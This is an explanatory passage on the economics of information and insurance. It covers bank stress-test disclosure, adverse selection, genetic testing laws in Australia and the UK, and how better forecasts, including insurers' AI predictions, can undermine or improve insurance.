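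The results change if banks know their own forecasts. Suppose the benefit of having at least 1 unit of cash is worth 0.5. The bank at 1.4 has only a 10% chance of falling short, so it will not sell for less than 1.35. In good times it therefore rejects the price of 1.1. Without that bank, the average drops to 1.0, which is too low for the bank at 1.2, and once that bank leaves too, nobody can sell for 1. Insurers call this adverse selection, where those who know their risk is low refuse to pay a price based on the average. If the regulator publishes nothing, there are now 1.6 expected shortfalls even in good times, and publishing every forecast reduces them to 0.7. Goldstein and Leitner show that the regulator may then need several grades, so that strong banks can sell at better prices. If the regulator must also follow a fixed rule under which stronger banks never end up worse off than weaker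 ones, full disclosure is sometimes the best policy.

In each case the regulator has to commit to a grading rule before seeing the results. Otherwise it might be tempted to pass every bank in a crisis, and investors would soon ignore the grades.

### The case for publishing more

Unlike the banks in this model, real banks can choose how much risk to take. Goldstein and Sapra describe the usual argument for disclosure, known as market discipline. If investors can see that a bank is taking large risks, they will charge it more for funds or refuse to lend, and a bank that expects this will take fewer risks. In the 1980s, many American savings and loan associations were paying more interest on deposits than they earned on old mortgages. Their accounts still listed the mortgages at their original values, so the losses showed up only gradually. Accounts based on market prices would arguably have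 exposed the problem earlier, when it was cheaper to fix. Publishing test results also exposes regulators to criticism if their tests are too easy or if they do nothing about banks that fail them.

Goldstein and Sapra list other costs besides lost risk-sharing. Bank managers may make poor long-term decisions to pass the test. Investors may overreact to a published result and start a run. They may also gather less information of their own, and regulators could then learn less from market prices. Goldstein and Sapra still judge disclosure beneficial overall because it makes the financial system more stable, and they think most of the costs come from publishing detailed results for individual banks.

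Evidence from stress tests does not settle how large the Hirshleifer effect is. Share prices move when results come out, so investors learn something from them. But Goldstein and Leitner point out that governments often publish results alongside other measures. In 2009 the US government also promised capital to banks that could not raise it privately, and it probably published the results mainly to make that promise credible. During the same crisis, the Federal Reserve kept secret the names of banks that used its special lending programmes.

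The Federal Reserve's stress-test disclosures have long been closer to publishing every forecast than to publishing only pass or fail grades. In 2013 it published projections of each bank's capital ratios, income and losses by type of loan in a severe recession. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed's board voted 6–1 in September 2026 to seek comments every year on the scenarios and models behind the tests, and to average each bank's results over two years.

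## Health risks, genetic tests and better forecasts

Regulators publish bank stress test results to everyone at once, but news about a person's health may reach the patient, the insurer or both. If both learn that someone is likely to fall ill, the insurer charges that person more, and the Hirshleifer effect follows. If only the patient learns it, there is adverse selection, as with the banks that knew their own forecasts. People who expect to be ill buy the most cover, which pushes up the price for everyone.

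A law that forbids insurers to use health information protects people from a price rise after bad news. But it leaves buyers knowing more than insurers, so it does not restore the situation in which neither side knew. Governments therefore have to weigh adverse selection against reclassification risk, the risk that new information about a person raises the price of their future insurance.

### Comparing the two losses

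Handel, Hendel and Whinston (2015), in *Equilibria in Health Exchanges*, estimated both losses using 2004 to 2009 records from a large American employer. The records covered the health plan choices and medical claims of 20,963 employees and family members. Medical software predicted the cost of each person's care in the coming year, and the predictions averaged $4,878. Partway through the period, the employer replaced its plans and made everyone choose again, which helped Handel and colleagues separate people's dislike of risk from habit. They estimated that the average household would be indifferent between taking and refusing a bet with an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing $693.

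They then simulated an insurance exchange, a regulated market where insurers compete to sell standard one-year plans. Everyone had to buy either a generous plan that paid about 90% of medical costs or a basic one that paid about 60%. When insurers had to charge everyone the same price for the same plan, sicker people preferred the generous plan, which made it too expensive for healthier people, and eventually everyone bought the basic plan. A person would have paid $619 a year for the chance to buy the generous plan at its average cost for the whole population.

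In another simulation, insurers could divide people into four groups by health and charge each group a different price. More people bought the generous plan, but anyone whose health got worse now faced higher premiums. At age 25, a person with typical risk aversion would have been willing to pay $3,082 a year until 65 to have a single price for everyone instead. That is about five times the $619 loss from adverse selection. The loss from health-based pricing grew when insurers could use more detailed health information.

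People buy one year of cover at a time, so whatever they and their insurers learn this year arrives before they can insure against next year's risks. Hirshleifer thought this order of events was harmful.

The $3,082 figure is based on constant income. Young people are usually healthier and earn less, so health-based prices save them money when they have least of it. The loss is smaller if incomes rise with age, but this benefit disappears if insurers can also charge by age. Employees of one large firm may differ from people who buy their own insurance. Handel and colleagues note that Bundorf, Levin and Mahoney found a much smaller loss from reclassification risk, partly because people in that study could always switch to a cheap plan.

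### What insurance was worth before the news

Economists usually measure the value of insurance by what people will pay for it. In *Measuring Ex Ante Welfare in Insurance Markets*, Hendren (2021) points out that this measure misses the value of covering any risk people have already learned about.

In Hendren's example, each person has $30 and will lose some amount between $0 and $10, with every amount equally likely. They dislike risk more than the two farmers did, and their utility from having *c* dollars is −1/(2*c*²). Being uninsured is as good to them as having √(20 × 30), or about $24.50, for sure, so each person would pay up to $5.50 for full cover. The average loss is $5, so insurance at that price makes each person better off by the equivalent of 50 cents.

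Suppose instead that people learn their own losses before they can buy insurance, while the insurer learns nothing. At a price of $5, only people who will lose at least $5 buy, and their losses average $7.50. If the insurer raises the price to $7.50, the remaining buyers lose $8.75 on average, and so on until nobody is left. This collapse does harm, because before the news everyone would have paid 50 cents more than the average cost of insuring them. An economist who studied the market only after the news would miss that harm, because each person would then be willing to pay exactly what they would cost the insurer. If the insurer also knew each person's loss, it would charge that amount, and people would still have no protection.

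Hendren applied this reasoning to health insurance in Massachusetts for people with incomes around 1.5 times the poverty line. Requiring everyone to have insurance lowered welfare by $45 a person when measured by what people would pay once they knew something about their health, but it was worth $169 a person when measured from before they knew anything. The best price for insurance was also about 30% lower on the second measure, $1,117 instead of $1,581.

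Nobody can observe what people would have paid for insurance before they knew anything about their health, so Hendren inferred it from their later demand and an assumed level of risk aversion. He also assumed that insured and uninsured people have similar incomes and are equally averse to risk. The requirement is worth having only if people's coefficient of relative risk aversion is above about 1.7, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility.

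### Paying more when the odds are unclear

People also pay more for insurance when they don't know the exact odds. In *On Information and the Demand for Insurance*, Gandhi, Samek and Serrano-Padial (2020) asked more than 4,000 Americans how much they would pay to insure a product that might fail, with up to $10 of real money at stake. Some questions gave the exact probability of failure, while others gave only a range or described a multi-stage lottery. In a second survey, more than 5,000 people said what they would pay to insure a used car against a defect costing up to $5,000.

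In both surveys, and in a laboratory experiment with undergraduates, people offered to pay more for insurance when the probability of loss was uncertain. The extra payment was sometimes as large as the expected loss. This reaction to uncertain odds differs from the Hirshleifer effect, in which news changes the odds. Hirshleifer's farmers would pay the same for insurance against a vague 10% risk as against an exact one.

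Gandhi and colleagues conclude that people are better off informed, even though unclear odds raise demand for insurance. The people who paid the most extra when the odds were unclear tended to be less averse to risk in general, so vague information led the wrong people to buy insurance. From these answers and data on car insurance claims, they estimated that the confusion lowered consumers' welfare by 7% in a competitive market and 40% under a monopoly.

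### A test that splits the price

*Medical Testing and Insurance Markets* (Rees, 2004) gives an example of how a genetic test can destroy insurance. One person in ten has a 50% chance of losing €100,000, and the other nine each have a 1% chance. The average probability is 5.9%, so if nobody can tell who is at high risk, everyone can buy full cover for €5,900. If a perfect test becomes available and insurers see the results, people at high risk pay €50,000 and people at low risk pay €1,000.

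Suppose each person has an income of €60,000 and logarithmic utility. Before the test existed, everyone had €54,100 left after paying for insurance. With the test, each person faces a 10% chance of having €10,000 left and a 90% chance of having €59,000 left, which is worth as much to them as €49,400 for sure. The test therefore costs each person the equivalent of €4,700, although average premiums stay the same.

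Prevention can make up for this loss. Suppose someone at high risk can have a €10,000 treatment that cuts the probability of the loss from 50% to 25%. That person pays €35,000 for treatment and insurance together, and the average cost per person falls from €5,900 to €4,400. This saving is just enough to make people willing to take the test. If the treatment cut the probability only to 35%, testing would still save an average of €500 per person, but people would refuse the test because of the risk that their premiums would rise.

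Banning insurers from using the results would solve the problem if everyone kept buying full cover at €5,900. But people who know they are at low risk have a reason to leave, because a rival insurer could offer them €70,000 of cover for €750 and still make a profit. Someone with a 50% chance of losing €100,000 would not want that contract, because it leaves €30,000 uncovered.

In a competitive market, insurers may sell full cover at the high-risk price and a small amount of cover at the low-risk price. With the incomes assumed here, the cheaper contract can cover only about €42,000 before people at high risk prefer it to full cover.

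| Situation | High-risk person buys | Low-risk person buys | Certain income of equal value, judged before testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test exists | Full cover for €5,900 | Full cover for €5,900 | €54,100 |
| Insurers see all results | Full cover for €50,000 | Full cover for €1,000 | €49,400 |
| Insurers may not use results, and everyone keeps full cover | Full cover for €5,900 | Full cover for €5,900 | €54,100 |
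| Insurers may not use results, and buyers separate | Full cover for €50,000 | €42,000 of cover for €420 | €48,300 |

A ban could therefore remove the whole loss or make it worse, depending on how buyers respond.

### Ban, duty to disclose or free use

Governments can also let people decide whether to be tested but require them to report any results they have. Under this duty to disclose, people who have not been tested can still buy insurance at €5,900, since neither they nor the insurer knows their risk. They lose that price if they take the test, so they will take it only if early treatment is valuable enough. A Tinbergen Institute (2016) seminar notice summarises Richard Peter's comparison of four policies in a model with prevention, where a duty to disclose was the best and a ban was the worst.

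Some laws let people choose whether to share their test results with insurers. Rees explains that insurers who cannot tell who has been tested will then treat anyone who reports nothing as high-risk. People no longer have a reason to avoid the test, because staying untested does not get them the €5,900 price. Everyone ends up with full cover, but low-risk people pay €1,000 and high-risk people pay €50,000. Rees suggests that a tax on low-risk contracts could pay for a subsidy to high-risk ones.

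Hoy and Durnin (2012), in *The Potential Economic Impact of a Ban*, nevertheless supported a ban in Canada for the time being. They did not dispute that adverse selection could raise prices. Suppose half of a group of 40-year-olds have a 5% chance of dying within ten years and the other half have a 3% chance. If everyone buys the same amount of life insurance, the break-even price is $4,000 for $100,000 of cover. If the high-risk half buys three times as much as the low-risk half, the break-even price rises to $4,500.

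But very few people have a gene that raises their risk of death this much. Hoy and Durnin cite simulations by Macdonald in which hidden information about all single-gene disorders would raise life insurance prices by at most about 3%. Life insurers usually can't stop people from buying several policies, so limiting the cover in a cheap contract is a poor way to keep out people at high risk. A ban could also encourage people to take useful tests they now avoid for fear of higher premiums. Hoy and Durnin warned that their conclusion might change as testing became cheaper and more informative.

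*Imperfect Private Information in Insurance Markets*, a 2026 paper using the US Health and Retirement Study, reports that people at high risk typically underestimate their risk and people at low risk overestimate theirs. Both mistakes should weaken adverse selection, because they make the two groups' demand for insurance more alike. A more accurate test could correct these mistakes.

### Insuring before the test

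The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed in 1994 that people buy insurance against the test result itself. His *Genetic Insurance* describes a policy in which a customer pays a small fee before the test and receives a large payment if the result is bad, enough to cover the higher price of health insurance or the expected cost of the disease. In Rees's example, a policy that paid for the customer's health insurance after the test, whatever its price, would cost €5,900, or €4,400 if the effective treatment were available. People could then take the test without any financial risk. Tabarrok notes that John Cochrane later extended the idea to any news that changes the price of a person's health insurance.

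This is the same solution as having the two farmers meet a day earlier, but it is hard to arrange insurance before anyone knows anything about their risk. Many people already know which diseases run in their family. If insurers know this too, they will charge people with a bad family history more for insurance against the test result. If insurers do not know, those people will buy the most cover, and adverse selection returns. Tabarrok would have made it illegal to take a test without first buying this insurance. Rees objects that people with different family histories would still pay different prices, so even compulsory cover would not spread the cost across the whole population.

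### What the law allows

Since 8 October 2026, the Australian Parliament's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (2026) has banned life insurers from asking for genetic test results or using them to set terms. The ban also covers the fact that someone has had a test. Penalties can reach A$1.65 million, according to Cueto's *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force* (2026). Under the industry's earlier voluntary rules, insurers could ask for results from people who wanted more than A$500,000 of death cover, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026). The government argued in the Australian Treasury's *Draft regulations released ahead of the ban* (2026) that testing can save lives and that people should not have to worry about losing access to life insurance.

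The Australian law has an exception for people who volunteer a result and agree in writing to its use, provided that this use does not disadvantage them. Someone with a good result might therefore get a lower price. If many people did this, the rest would be riskier on average, and insurers would have to charge them more.

Britain relies on an agreement between the government and insurers. The UK government's *Code on genetic testing and insurance* (2025) lets insurers ask for the result of only one predictive test, for Huntington's disease, and only when someone applies for more than £500,000 of life insurance. British insurers can still use family history (*Genomics and insurance in the United Kingdom*), and the Australian law also lets insurers ask about diseases diagnosed in a person's relatives. People with a bad family history can therefore face higher prices in both countries, even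 if a test would show that they had not inherited the disease.

### Forecasts that people can act on

A storm warning usually arrives after people have bought insurance. Home insurance policies often last a year, so a warning three days ahead leaves existing cover in place. It also gives people time to close shutters or leave. The warning therefore helps people make better decisions (the Blackwell effect) without destroying much insurance.

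A forecast that arrives before people buy insurance has to be more useful than one that arrives afterwards, to make up for the cover it prevents. Suppose hail will destroy one roof among 100 houses this year, at a cost of $100,000. Each household has $200,000 and logarithmic utility. Without a forecast, each can buy full insurance for $1,000. If a forecast will identify the house before anyone has bought insurance, and nobody can protect the roof, each household faces a risk as bad as a certain loss of $1,382, which is $382 more than the premium.

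If the unlucky household can save the roof by spending $20,000 on reinforcement, that figure drops to $211, and the forecast makes everyone better off ex ante, as it would at any reinforcement cost below about $79,000. The households could do slightly better by agreeing before the forecast to share the cost of reinforcement, at $200 each. If only the insurer had the forecast and used it only to refuse cover to that house, the owner would still lose the roof, without insurance or a warning.

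In *Prediction Machines*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb study how more accurate AI predictions could change these choices. People who cannot predict what will happen often follow a fixed rule and protect themselves in case it turns out badly. Better predictions let them choose a different action for each situation, so they need less protection.

### When insurers can predict better

In *The Crystal Ball Paradox* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2026), the insurance economist Justin Sydnor warns that insurers' growing ability to predict losses could undermine insurance. If an insurer knew three to six months ahead which houses would burn or suffer hail damage, it would have to charge those households the full cost of the loss. If annual policies renewed evenly through the year, a quarter to a half of them would come up for renewal between the prediction and the damage. Sydnor argues that insurers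 should use the technology to prevent losses instead of picking the safest customers.

AI may also give insurers knowledge that their customers lack. *Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) models a buyer who knows their own lifestyle but not whether they have a hidden physical weakness. The insurer knows neither fact, but it knows from its data how often the two go together. It could tailor its contracts to this pattern, but buyers could then infer some of what it knows from the contracts. The insurer profits most by revealing the pattern in some cases and offering everyone the same contract in others.

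In this model, competition from insurers without the data makes buyers better off and raises total welfare. Forcing the insurer to publish its data also helps buyers but lowers total welfare. Once everyone knows the pattern, the insurer offers low-risk buyers only partial cover in cases where it would otherwise give everyone full cover.

Even an insurer that wants to prevent losses may have trouble doing so. Chan (2026), in *Risk Design*, notes that the best prevention services may attract the people most likely to need them. A plan with excellent heart monitoring, for example, might attract many people with heart disease. Competing insurers may then have to weaken their prevention services, stop offering separate plans for different risks, or subsidise high-risk customers. More generous cover can help, because an insurer that pays a larger share of the bills saves more when it prevents an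 illness. If insurers cut prevention services that patients cannot buy for themselves, more people will suffer preventable losses.
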